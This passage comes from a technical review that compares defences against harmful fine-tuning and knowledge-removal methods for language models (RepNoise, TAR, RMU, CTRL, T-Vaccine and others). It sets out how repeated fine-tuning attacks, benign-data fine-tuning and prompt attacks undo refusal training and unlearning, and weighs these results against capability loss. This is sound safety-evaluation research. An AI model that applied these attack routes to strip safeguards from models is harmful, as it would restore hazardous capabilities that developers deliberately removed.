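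Tamirisa and colleagues' results table doesn't include an undefended Llama-2 model, so it can't show how much RepNoise lowered the MT-Bench score. The loss was negligible if the starting score was 6.3, but 0.8 points if it was 7.0. Another team's score for the undefended model would not be a reliable baseline, because MT-Bench scores vary too much between teams.

The score of 6.2 suggests that the RepNoise model can hold a conversation, so its writing probably didn't collapse completely in a way that the multiple-choice tests missed. Tamirisa and colleagues call the base model "Llama-2-7B", but they most likely mean the chat version, because the score would be surprisingly high for the plain one.

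The same mismatch affects their safety scores. After fine-tuning attacks, the RepNoise model complied with harmful requests in 74.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the undefended Llama-3 model. An undefended Llama-2 model might have complied even more often, so this does not prove that RepNoise made things worse. Still, the attacks succeeded almost three times in four, so RepNoise gave little protection against them.

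### The resistance fails on repeated attacks

Rosati and colleagues had already found several limits to the defence. An attack with 10,000 examples and a learning rate about four times the highest in their standard attacks raised harmfulness to 0.74. So did an attack with 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions, although 100 examples from the collection used in the defence left the score at 0.06. They describe RepNoise as unreliable when the attacker's data differ from the defender's.

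Qi and colleagues then tested the defense under conditions it was supposed to withstand. They used the released model and the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the attack's training examples. They ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but an attacker can repeat an attack until it works, and at two of the three learning rates the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

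The attacks succeeded more consistently when a widely used training library replaced the original attack code, and the defended model was then about as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original attacks may have been weaker because their code trained on the questions and on the filler tokens that make examples equally long, as well as on the harmful answers.

Rosati and colleagues described the test questions as unseen, but Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of them also appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. They repeated the experiment with 4,986 new attack examples and 699 separate test questions. The defended and undefended models again showed no significant difference after the attack.

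Harmless data could also undo the defence. After 25 passes through 100 examples, the model largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions. One set of examples taught it to act as an obedient assistant, and another contained ordinary instructions and answers. Neither set contained harmful requests, so the model could hardly have learned the harmful content from them and must have kept most of that content through the RepNoise training.

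Qi and colleagues give no capability figures for RepNoise. They tested only TAR on exams, arithmetic, programming and conversation, so their retest changes the estimate of RepNoise's resistance but not the estimate of its capability loss.

### An efficient defence or a weak one?

The retest makes it hard to argue that RepNoise lets a developer protect a refusal safeguard with almost no loss of general capability. That argument relies on the main setting, where harmfulness after the strongest standard attack fell from 0.73 to 0.12 for a loss of about one point on general tests. The protection covered only particular runs of particular attacks, and a persistent attacker could get past it.

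The model's internal activations also suggest that RepNoise removed very little. Rosati and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful answers from safe ones. At the main setting, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the defence leaves most of the harmful representations in place, it is unsurprising that it leaves general knowledge in place too. However, a probe can't show how much harmful know-how remains, because a model can recognise a harmful answer without being able to write one.

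The probe was clearly less accurate on a version with β = 4, which had apparently lost more information about harm. But this version was also much easier to attack, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.12 for the main setting. So the little resistance that RepNoise has may not come from removing information at all. There are no capability scores for the β = 4 version, which would have been the more useful one to test because it might show how much capability is lost when more information is removed.

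TAR's biosecurity model also gave way to repeated attacks but lost far more capability, so weak resistance doesn't fully explain RepNoise's small reported loss. The contrast is some evidence that TAR's loss came from its training process, but the two defences also had different base models and targets. RepNoise targets the willingness to answer harmful questions, which exams hardly depend on, and it might reduce capability more if it targeted hazardous scientific knowledge.

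## Eight knowledge-removal methods compared on one model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score by five points, whereas it had lowered general test scores by only about one point when used to reduce a model's willingness to answer harmful questions. TAR and a simple method called gradient difference lowered MMLU by twice as much, and their models could barely hold a conversation. Only TAR made the model much more resistant to fine-tuning.

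### How the methods remove knowledge

Each method used 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology forget set for training, and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as a retain set. Because the base model, the knowledge targeted for removal and the data stay the same, differences in capability loss should come from the methods and their settings.

Besides TAR, RepNoise and RMU, which pushes activations on forget-set text towards random vectors, the comparison includes five methods:

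- Gradient difference trains the model to predict forget-set text badly and retain-set text well, by widening the gap between the two losses.
- RMU with latent adversarial training adds a simulated attacker that alters the model's activations on forget-set text during training. The model has to suppress the knowledge despite those changes.
- Representation rerouting trains the activations on forget-set text to point at right angles to their original directions.
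- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write about the subject as if it knew nothing about it.
- K-FADE changes the weights in ways that do the most harm to predictions on forget-set text while barely changing the model's outputs on retain text.

K-FADE, which the first version of the paper calls PullBack & proJect, is the most direct attempt to avoid general capability loss. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, describe it as a few "uphill" steps, meaning steps that raise the loss on the forget set. In outline, each step is

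Δθ = η (G + δI)⁻¹ g.

Here g is the direction in which the forget-set loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G estimates how strongly each change in the weights would alter the outputs on retain text, and δ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse shortens the step in directions that would alter those outputs the most and lengthens it in the others. For eight billion weights, G would have 64 billion billion entries, so K-FADE uses an approximation.

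### Exam scores and conversation scores

Che and colleagues saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the model, from each training run. They also tested TAR-Bio-v2, the second biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the best combined score. AGIEval consists of multiple-choice questions from exams written for people, and the WMDP columns cover only biosecurity. The post-tampering score comes from whichever tampering attack worked best.

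| Method | MMLU | Retention above chance, MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | WMDP before tampering | WMDP after tampering | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 64 | 100% | 41 | 7.8 | 70 | 71 | 0.00 |
| K-FADE | 63 | 97% | 40 | 7.8 | 31 | 64 | 0.85 |
| Representation rerouting | 61 | 92% | 44 | 7.6 | 26 | 66 | 0.96 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 60 | 90% | 39 | 7.1 | 32 | 64 | 0.73 |
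| RMU | 59 | 87% | 42 | 6.8 | 26 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 59 | 87% | 37 | 7.1 | 29 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 59 | 87% | 37 | 7.6 | 24 | 71 | 0.95 |
| TAR | 54 | 74% | 31 | 1.2 | 28 | 36 | 0.09 |
| Gradient difference | 52 | 69% | 32 | 1.3 | 25 | 67 | 0.17 |

Models trained with gradient difference or TAR kept about 70% of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU but lost almost all of its conversational ability, scoring close to the minimum on MT-Bench. The team also read some of these models' output and concluded that poor fluency was the main problem. No other method reduced scores by more than 5 points on MMLU or 1.0 on MT-Bench.

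One reason for the gap is that errors accumulate in long answers. Suppose each word a damaged model writes has a 1% chance of derailing its answer. The model would rarely derail on MMLU, where it just chooses a letter, but only 13% of its 200-word answers would avoid such an error.

AGIEval scores fell between the two. Guessing would score 25%, and the model trained with TAR scored 6 points above that, compared with 16 for the undefended model. Small differences on this test mean little, because the rerouted model scored three points higher than the undefended one.

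The TAR row probably shows the released model, TAR-Bio-v2. Its scores of 28% on WMDP and 54% on MMLU nearly match those reported for that model by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. The team's own TAR run was much lighter than the original, with 200 outer steps and 16-step simulated attacks. If the row does show the released model, the result is another test of a model already known to write badly, and that model was trained on different data from the other methods. Qi and colleagues gave it a higher MT-Bench score, 5.3, but found that the score depended heavily on the prompt format, which may explain much of the difference.

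### How much of the loss could be biology

Damage to knowledge of biology and medicine could explain most of the smaller losses on MMLU, since about a tenth of the exam's questions concern those subjects. If a method lowered accuracy on those questions from 70% to 25% and affected nothing else, the overall score would fall by 4.5 points, and RMU, RepNoise and ELM each lowered it by 5. RMU lowered the score by only 1.5 points on the same base model when Tamirisa and colleagues excluded the related subjects, which fits this explanation, although their data and settings also differed. Scores for each subject would show whether the explanation is right, but the paper comparing the eight methods gives only averages.

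This explanation can't account for losses of 10 or 12 points, or for a collapse in conversational ability. K-FADE also lost only one point while lowering WMDP accuracy from 70% to 31%, so it must have left most of the neighbouring biology intact. Much of the overlap therefore seems avoidable, at least when the suppression doesn't have to last.

RepNoise's larger loss is consistent with the idea that targeting scientific knowledge reduces general capability more than targeting willingness to answer. But Che and colleagues also changed the settings, giving the noise term a weight of 2 instead of the original 0.001, and the ascent term a weight of only 0.01. A high noise weight had weakened the defence in Rosati and colleagues' tests, so RepNoise may have performed better with other settings.

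### One score for forgetting and capability

The combined score subtracts the loss of general capability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25).

W and W′ are the WMDP accuracies of the undefended and defended models. U and U′ are their general utilities, where

utility = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ (MT-Bench / 10).

Che and colleagues gave MT-Bench half the weight because it is the only one of the three benchmarks that measures fluency. The undefended model scores 0, and a model that does no better than chance on WMDP and loses no general capability scores 1.

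The undefended model's utility is 0.16 + 0.1025 + 0.39 = 0.6525. TAR's is 0.135 + 0.0775 + 0.06 = 0.2725, a loss of 0.38. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. Representation rerouting lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and utility by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

MT-Bench accounts for 0.33 of TAR's 0.38 loss in utility. If the utility score averaged only the two multiple-choice tests, TAR would score 0.71, gradient difference 0.77, and RMU with latent adversarial training 0.78, even though only the last of these leaves a model that can still hold a conversation.

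The formula penalises severe loss of general capability more reliably than *TamperTest* does. A model that guessed on every exam and got the lowest mark for conversation would score −0.06, slightly worse than a model with no defence.

The score's main weakness as a measure of tamper resistance is that it uses WMDP accuracy before any attack. ELM scores 0.95, yet the best tampering attack raised its WMDP accuracy to 71%, the same as the undefended model's. When post-tampering accuracy replaces W′ in the formula, RMU scores highest at 0.16, followed by K-FADE at 0.12 and representation rerouting at 0.07. TAR scores −0.09 and gradient difference −0.77. By this stricter measure, none of the eight methods offers a good compromise.

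### What the best checkpoint implies about the others

Because the table shows each method's best checkpoint, it also sets an upper limit on how well the other seven methods did. Gradient difference never scored above 0.17, so at every checkpoint its utility fell by at least the drop in WMDP accuracy minus 8 points. A checkpoint that had lowered WMDP accuracy by 20 points, to 50%, would have lost at least 12 points of utility.

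General capability had already declined by the time the biology knowledge was gone, so stopping the training earlier would not have rescued this model unless the right moment fell between two checkpoints. The same applies to the team's own TAR run, which scored at most 0.09. By the time its WMDP accuracy had fallen 20 points, it would have lost at least 16 points of utility.

### Large losses without resistance

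The tampering attacks included altering the model's activations, deleting 15% of its weights, and nine kinds of fine-tuning. Che and colleagues say the fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their appendix lists several attacks with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. Even those are far shorter than the 500- and 1,000-step attacks Tamirisa and colleagues used.

Gradient difference lost the most on MMLU and gained almost no tamper resistance. Tampering raised its WMDP accuracy from 25% to 67%, close to the undefended model's 71%. Nearly all the hazardous knowledge was apparently still in the weights, so removing it can't have caused the model's collapse in conversation. Other methods trained on the same data suppressed this knowledge about as well and kept the model fluent. This is clearly optimisation damage, and a likely source is the forget-set loss, which has no upper limit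 and which the team gave a weight of 14.

TAR had a similar loss, but its accuracy reached only 36% after the best attack. According to the text, only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, but the table implies a maximum rise of 8. Che and colleagues call this resistance "unremarkable" because the model is so poor at everything else. That is a little harsh, since the model still scores 54% on MMLU, so it can handle multiple-choice questions and must have lost access to the biology in particular. But if this is the released model, Qi and colleagues overcame its resistance with longer attacks.

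Among the six methods that left the model fluent, a larger loss of general capability seldom came with more resistance to tampering. K-FADE lost one point on MMLU and had a post-tampering score of 64%, while RepNoise lost five points and had a score of 65%. ELM also lost five points and offered no protection. RMU may be an exception, since it had the lowest post-tampering score of the six (57%) and the largest drop on MT-Bench. Adding latent adversarial training should have made RMU more robust, but it raised the post-tampering score to 64%.

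Post-attack scores can overstate how much knowledge survived removal, because some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. But the shortest attack here, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, is unlikely to have taught the model much of what WMDP tests, yet it raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

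Some of the suppressed knowledge was accessible without tampering. The best prompt attack raised ELM's accuracy from 24% to 38%. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 57.3% for ELM after adding irrelevant Hindi text to the prompt. The same paper found RMU and TAR much more robust to such prompts.

### The same method on other models

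Che and colleagues tested a single base model and caution that others may behave differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied RMU to four models, with very uneven results:

| Model | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, RMU | WMDP biosecurity, undefended | WMDP biosecurity, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.3 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 37.2 |
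| Qwen3-32B | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 60.2 | 51.1 | 64.5 | 27.4 |

RMU caused no loss on Qwen3-32B, but it also removed no knowledge from it. The largest loss, 9.1 points, came on Zephyr, where RMU also brought WMDP accuracy closest to chance. Greater removal also came with greater loss on Llama-3.1-8B, where a variant called Adaptive-RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by six points more than RMU did and MMLU accuracy by four points more.

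However, more thorough suppression doesn't always lower general capability that much. RSV, another method in the comparison, reduced Zephyr's WMDP accuracy to 27.9%, almost the same as RMU's 27.4%, but reduced its MMLU score by only 3.6 points. More than half of RMU's MMLU loss on Zephyr was therefore avoidable at that level of suppression.

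## Seven defences retrained with default and tuned settings

Che and colleagues compared ways of removing knowledge from one model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues compared seven defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, which they trained themselves on three base models. CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, which is worse than guessing, and attackers could still make the models harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data did the same damage.

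### The defences and their settings

The base models were Llama-3-8B, which has had no chat training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training each defence on each model gave 21 defended models. The seven defences work in quite different ways:

- Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that the step achieves less.
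- CRL (contrastive representation learning) pulls the model's activations on different harmful requests together, so that the model can't tell them apart well enough to give a detailed answer.
- CTRL rewrites ordinary training answers into wording that the model finds more predictable.
- RSN-Tune looks for neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, leaves out those that general tasks also need, and trains the rest to refuse.
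- SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.
- T-Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway.
- TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

The team mostly used the settings that each defence's developers had published. But they trained CTRL for 5 passes through the data instead of 50, because 50 caused too much forgetting, and they multiplied SDD's learning rate by 40 because the published rate had little effect.

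They also checked their versions of the defences against the original results. Booster lowered a Llama-2 model's post-attack harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. RSN-Tune gave no measurable protection, but neither did its developers' own code when the team ran it.

### Nine attacks and a limit on lost capability

Hossain and colleagues attacked every model in nine ways. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on 1,350 harmful examples, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and takes less compute. One of the six uses French translations, and three add phrases that encourage the model to comply. Two more attacks fine-tune on harmless text from books, as a careless user might. The last alters the numerical representation of the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

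The team tried 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and up to 1,024 steps. They kept the most harmful attack that stayed within their 10% limit on MMLU-Pro accuracy loss, since an attacker presumably wants a model that is both capable and compliant.

This limit means little for a model that the defence has already ruined. A model that scores 8% can't lose ten percentage points. If the limit is instead a tenth of the model's own score, it comes to four or five questions out of 560, which is within the margin of error. So for the two collapsed defences, the search in effect selected the most harmful model, regardless of its other capabilities.

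### How small a difference 560 questions can show

The sampling error of a test score depends on the accuracy p and the number of questions n:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a model gets 45% of 560 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560), or 2.1 percentage points. At 8% it is 1.1 points. The difference between two models near 45% has a standard error of about three points. This is usually smaller if both models answered the same questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. A drop of two or three points could easily be chance, but a drop of ten almost certainly isn't. The formula leaves out differences between training runs, which may be larger.

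MMLU-Pro also serves as a proxy for the model's other abilities. In the 28 combinations of model and attack where the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, scores for conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and one of two coding tests usually fell as much. Scores on the other coding test, which involves writing short Python programs, and on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP usually fell too, but by less. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no relationship with MMLU-Pro scores.

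Even the tests that best matched MMLU-Pro did so only loosely, with rank correlations from 0.46 to 0.69 for conversation, mathematics, both coding tests and WMDP (1 would be perfect agreement). A large fall in MMLU-Pro therefore suggests broad damage but doesn't show how far scores fell on any other test.

### Capability before attack

The table gives the main published losses. The defended scores for Booster and TAR-V, a variant of TAR, are calculated from the published changes. This calculation assumes that the undefended score of 38% belongs to the plain Llama model and the score of 46% to the chat-trained one. Retention above chance assumes that guessing would score 10%.

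| Defence | Base model | Undefended | Defended | Points lost | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Llama-3-8B | 38 | 7–9 | 29–31 | None |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46 | 7–9 | 37–39 | None |
| Booster, default settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46 | 32 | 14 | 61% |
| Booster, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46 | 38 | 8 | 78% |
| TAR-V, default settings | Llama-3-8B | 38 | 25 | 13 | 54% |
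| TAR-V, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B | 38 | 31 | 7 | 75% |

With default settings, Booster removed less of the model's above-chance accuracy than the defences in the first two rows, but the loss was still nearly two fifths. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Booster* that the defence maintains performance on downstream tasks, but they measured that performance after fine-tuning the model for each task, so the two findings are compatible.

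The CRL model that its developers released scored about 45%, the same as the undefended model, so any capability loss was too small for this test to detect. Under malicious attacks, its harmfulness averaged 0.85, the same as without a defence. CRL helped only when the fine-tuning data were harmless, lowering average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26. An early version of *TamperBench*, which called the defence Triplet, described it as often the most robust of those tested and the best at preserving capability. The later results support only the claim about capability.

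None of the seven retrained defences withstood the attacks. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

After malicious attacks, the CTRL and T-Vaccine models still averaged at least 0.70, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for undefended models of this size. A model can score 0.70 only if many of its answers are specific and convincing, so the attacked models could evidently write such answers. Either the defence had left their ability to write in place, or fine-tuning on 1,350 examples had restored it. Such a short training run could hardly have taught a model to write from nothing. However, the graders did not check whether the harmful advice was correct, so these scores are weak evidence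 of how much factual knowledge survived.

### What CTRL does to its training data

CTRL comes from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ),

where x_i is the i-th of n tokens. The team observed that safety-trained models find safe answers less surprising than ordinary text, and harmful answers more surprising. They reasoned that training on unsurprising text, even about cookery or history, would strengthen the model's preference for safe answers.

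A language model rewrites each answer at 25 combinations of two settings that control how varied its wording is. A program drops the versions that have become much less readable or helpful and keeps the three with the lowest perplexity. The model then revises those three again, for up to five rounds in total. To protect against later fine-tuning, Liu, Liang and colleagues rewrote a quarter of 2,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from three public collections, Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails.

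The CTRL paper reported no exam scores. It measured capability by rating the model's answers from 0 to 5 for relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and usefulness, and CTRL usually raised the rating. After one fine-tuning attack, for example, Llama-3-8B's rating was 3.88 with CTRL and 3.53 without. Both models had been attacked, so these ratings don't measure how CTRL affected the model before the attack.

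The rating also doesn't reflect the damage that MMLU-Pro detects. When Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL to the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the original helpfulness rating stayed about the same, but the MMLU-Pro score fell sharply.

### The same collapse without CTRL

To find the cause, Hossain and colleagues read the outputs of the CTRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model consistently repeated the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the real question. A letter copied this way would be right about one time in ten, so a score near 8% is almost no evidence about the model's knowledge.

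As a control, they then trained a model on the same mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails in the ordinary way, without any rewriting. It behaved identically, copying the worked examples.

Copying can't be the whole problem, because removing the examples from the prompt didn't help. Without them, the CTRL model still scored 8%. It repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options, or it gave a wrong answer. The control did worse, at 3%. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

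In Llama 3's chat format, the word "assistant" marks the beginning of the model's turn. A model that repeats it may no longer handle the start and end of its turn correctly, which would be a formatting problem rather than a loss of knowledge.

CTRL did cause one symptom. About 20% of the answers contained phrases such as "Rewritten response", which had leaked into the training data from the rewriting instructions. But this leak can't explain the low score, because the control had no rewritten data and collapsed anyway.

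The control provides the most direct evidence about cause in any of these experiments. The collapse occurred without CTRL's curation and without a harmful target, since Alpaca and Dolly consist of general instructions and answers. Overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge therefore cannot explain it. The damage came from optimisation, and a developer could have caused it without attempting a defence.

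The control doesn't separate the effects of the data and the settings. The answers in the mixture may be poor examples of exam reasoning. The original recipe also cuts off every text at 256 tokens, far shorter than an exam prompt with several worked examples, and a model trained for several passes on short texts might handle long ones badly. The team suspects the settings, the data or both, and describes the result as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. Training for one pass through the same data at a lower learning rate would take little compute and help identify the cause. If the score stayed near 46%, the cause would be the original settings.

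It also leaves open how much capability CTRL removes when the underlying training is sound. If a well-trained control scored 44% and a CTRL model 40%, the four-point loss would be due to the defence itself. The general collapse in the published runs hides any such difference.

### How T-Vaccine trains a model to refuse

T-Vaccine caused an equally large loss, but its training data were quite different. In *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the defence trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Each step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the small change in activations that would do most to make the safe answer less likely. For layer l it is

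ε_l = ρ · ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖,

where L is the loss on the safe answer, ∇_l L is its gradient with respect to the activations in that layer, and ‖∇L‖ is the size of the gradient over all the selected layers. The number ρ sets the strength of the disturbance and is 3 in the main experiments. The second pass adds ε_l to the activations, and the program updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer in spite of it. The hope is that the model will also withstand the shifts in activations that harmful fine-tuning causes.

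An earlier defence, Vaccine, disturbed every layer. T-Vaccine disturbs and trains only eight of the 32 layers at each step, mostly those where harmful text produces the largest gradients. This mainly helps by letting the training fit on a consumer graphics card, although Liu, Lin and colleagues also found that choosing layers this way improved resistance.

The recipe contains no exam questions, conversation or other general text to preserve ordinary abilities. It goes through 2,000 examples 20 times over 4,000 training steps, and every step rewards a safe answer to a harmful request. RepNoise's stability data were similarly narrow and its multiple-choice scores barely changed, so narrow data alone may not be enough to cause a collapse. But RepNoise went through its 10,000 pairs only once, and heavy repetition could explain the different results.

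The T-Vaccine version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed in ways that partly fit this recipe. When the prompt contained worked examples, it usually copied an example verbatim, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. Without the examples it scored 7%. It refused many of the exam questions, although they were harmless, and got others wrong. One would expect excess refusals from a model trained on little but refusals for 4,000 steps, but the wrong answers are harder to explain this way.

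Hossain and colleagues did not run an ordinary fine-tuning control for T-Vaccine, so the cause of its capability loss is less certain than for CTRL. Their retrained version does reproduce the original defence. On Llama-2-7B, it reached 91.2% accuracy after downstream fine-tuning, close to the published 92.4%, and gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

### Should T-Vaccine be judged before fine-tuning?

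Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that T-Vaccine may not have been designed to do well on harmless tasks before fine-tuning. Liu, Lin and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on request. Such a company trains a model to refuse, fine-tunes it on a customer's data for some task, and runs the result. In that setting, nobody uses the model in the state that TamperBench tested.

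The reply is fair for a fine-tuning service, because the original experiments measured accuracy on the customer's task when 100 of the customer's 1,000 examples are harmful, which is what matters in that setting. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B and use the T-Vaccine team's own versions of TAR and RepNoise.

| Safety training before the customer's fine-tuning | Film-review sentiment | News topics | School arithmetic |
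|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 88.4 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers | 95.0 | 89.2 | 17.6 |
| TAR | 94.2 | 88.2 | 14.6 |
| RepNoise | 93.0 | 86.6 | 12.8 |
| Vaccine | 92.0 | 86.4 | 14.0 |
| T-Vaccine | 92.4 | 86.8 | 14.0 |

The first two tasks only require the model to choose between two or four labels, which it can learn from 1,000 examples whatever state it starts in. Arithmetic depends more on ability the model already has, and T-Vaccine reduced the arithmetic score by about a quarter.

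The second row is a control that uses the same safe answers without the disturbance. The model trained this way lost only 1.2 points on arithmetic, while the four specialised defences lost between 4.2 and 6.0. The data therefore seem to have done little harm and the special procedures more, which is the opposite of what the CTRL control suggested. The evidence is weak, though. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a standard error of about 1.6 points for each score. All four comparisons also rely on the same control run.

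The reply fails for open-weight models because most people who download a chat model want to use it as it is, and someone who wants a general assistant has no narrow task on which to retrain it. A developer who released the T-Vaccine version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be giving the public a model that can't answer exam questions and expecting each user to retrain it for one task at a time.

### Searching for better settings

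The retrained defences might have failed because their default settings suited other models and weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested this for Booster and for TAR-V, a version of TAR from the T-Vaccine code that simulates one attack step instead of 64. They worked in three stages on each of the three base models:

1. They found the most harmful settings for a weakened LoRA attack on the undefended model. The attack had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data were harmful.
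2. They trained the defence with up to 30 different combinations of settings and kept the version that was least harmful after this attack.
3. They searched again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength attack on the chosen version.

For Booster, the search covered the learning rate, the amount of data, the number of passes and two settings that govern its strength. In its usual form, Booster minimises

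L_safe(θ) + λ · [ L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α · g/‖g‖) ],

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers, L_harm is the loss on harmful ones and g is the gradient of L_harm. The bracket is the progress that an attacker would make in one step of size α, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises that progress. The search allowed λ to vary from 1 to 20 and α from 0.01 to 0.5. It had no option to add general retain data.

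Capability losses shrank in five of the six combinations of defence and base model. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and TAR-V's loss on Llama-3-8B from 13 to 7. The search rewarded only low harmfulness after the attack, so the smaller capability losses were a by-product.

Each gain is borderline on its own. A six-point difference would be about twice its standard error if the two versions' errors were independent, and the team presumably chose clear examples to report. If tuning had no effect, at least five of six results would improve by chance about 11% of the time. Together, the results make a real improvement likely but leave its size uncertain.

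### Whether the recovered capability cost any resistance

The recovered capability counts as avoidable loss only where resistance held up. Against the weakened attack, tuning increased resistance in at least three of the six combinations:

| Defence | Base model | Harmfulness after weak attack, default | Harmfulness after weak attack, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
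| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The capability figures above are not for these combinations. But capability improved in five of the six, so at least two of these three models must have both become more resistant and lost less capability than with the default settings. For those models, part of the original capability loss had added no resistance.

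In the two cases with published capability changes, tuning recovered 6 of 14 points and 6 of 13, a little under half of the loss. This is more likely to underestimate the avoidable share than to overestimate it, because a search that also rewarded MMLU-Pro scores could have chosen settings that preserved more capability. The remaining seven or eight points could be an unavoidable effect of the resistance, or they could be damage that a wider search would have avoided.

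Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences, default or tuned, ended with a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Tuning did not reduce resistance to this attack, because the default versions had hardly any. A developer facing such an attacker would have done better to release the undefended model and keep all of its capability.

The search therefore shows that two defences reduced capability more than was necessary to stop a weak attacker. It can't show how much capability a model must lose to withstand a determined attacker, because none of the versions withstood one. Resisting a thousand steps of harmful fine-tuning may require much larger changes to the weights, so an avoidable loss at 64 steps is only modest evidence that the loss at a thousand steps would also be avoidable.

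## Defences that make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

The defences described so far try to stop fine-tuning from restoring harmful knowledge or behaviour. Three methods from 2025 instead try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a useless model. This collapse occurs after harmful fine-tuning and should affect only the attacker, whereas general capability loss occurs before any attack and affects every user. In the published tests, two of the methods lowered a Llama-2 chat model's score by less than one point before attack, but one of them lowered a Llama 3 model's score by more than six.

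### The original self-destructing model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the name for something narrower. They wanted a public model that would give an attacker no head start on one harmful task. For an attacker with n training examples, the head start is

gain(n) = best score starting from the public model − best score starting from random weights.

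If the gain is zero or less, the attacker might as well train a new model.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) was a forerunner of TAR. It simulates fine-tuning on the harmful task and changes the model's starting weights so that the fine-tuning works badly. It was tested on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to train to identify their gender. Even when attackers could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps, the protected model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a randomly initialised one. It learned to identify professions better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, although MLAC's training had included that task.

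Henderson and colleagues wanted to avoid general collapse, so they trained the network on the profession task throughout to keep it from possibly unlearning everything. The 2025 methods try to cause that general unlearning, but only after someone fine-tunes the model on harmful data.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

Self-degraded defence (SDD) is the simplest of the three. To build it, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired 8,000 harmful requests with well-written answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with bullying a child, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to give these answers.

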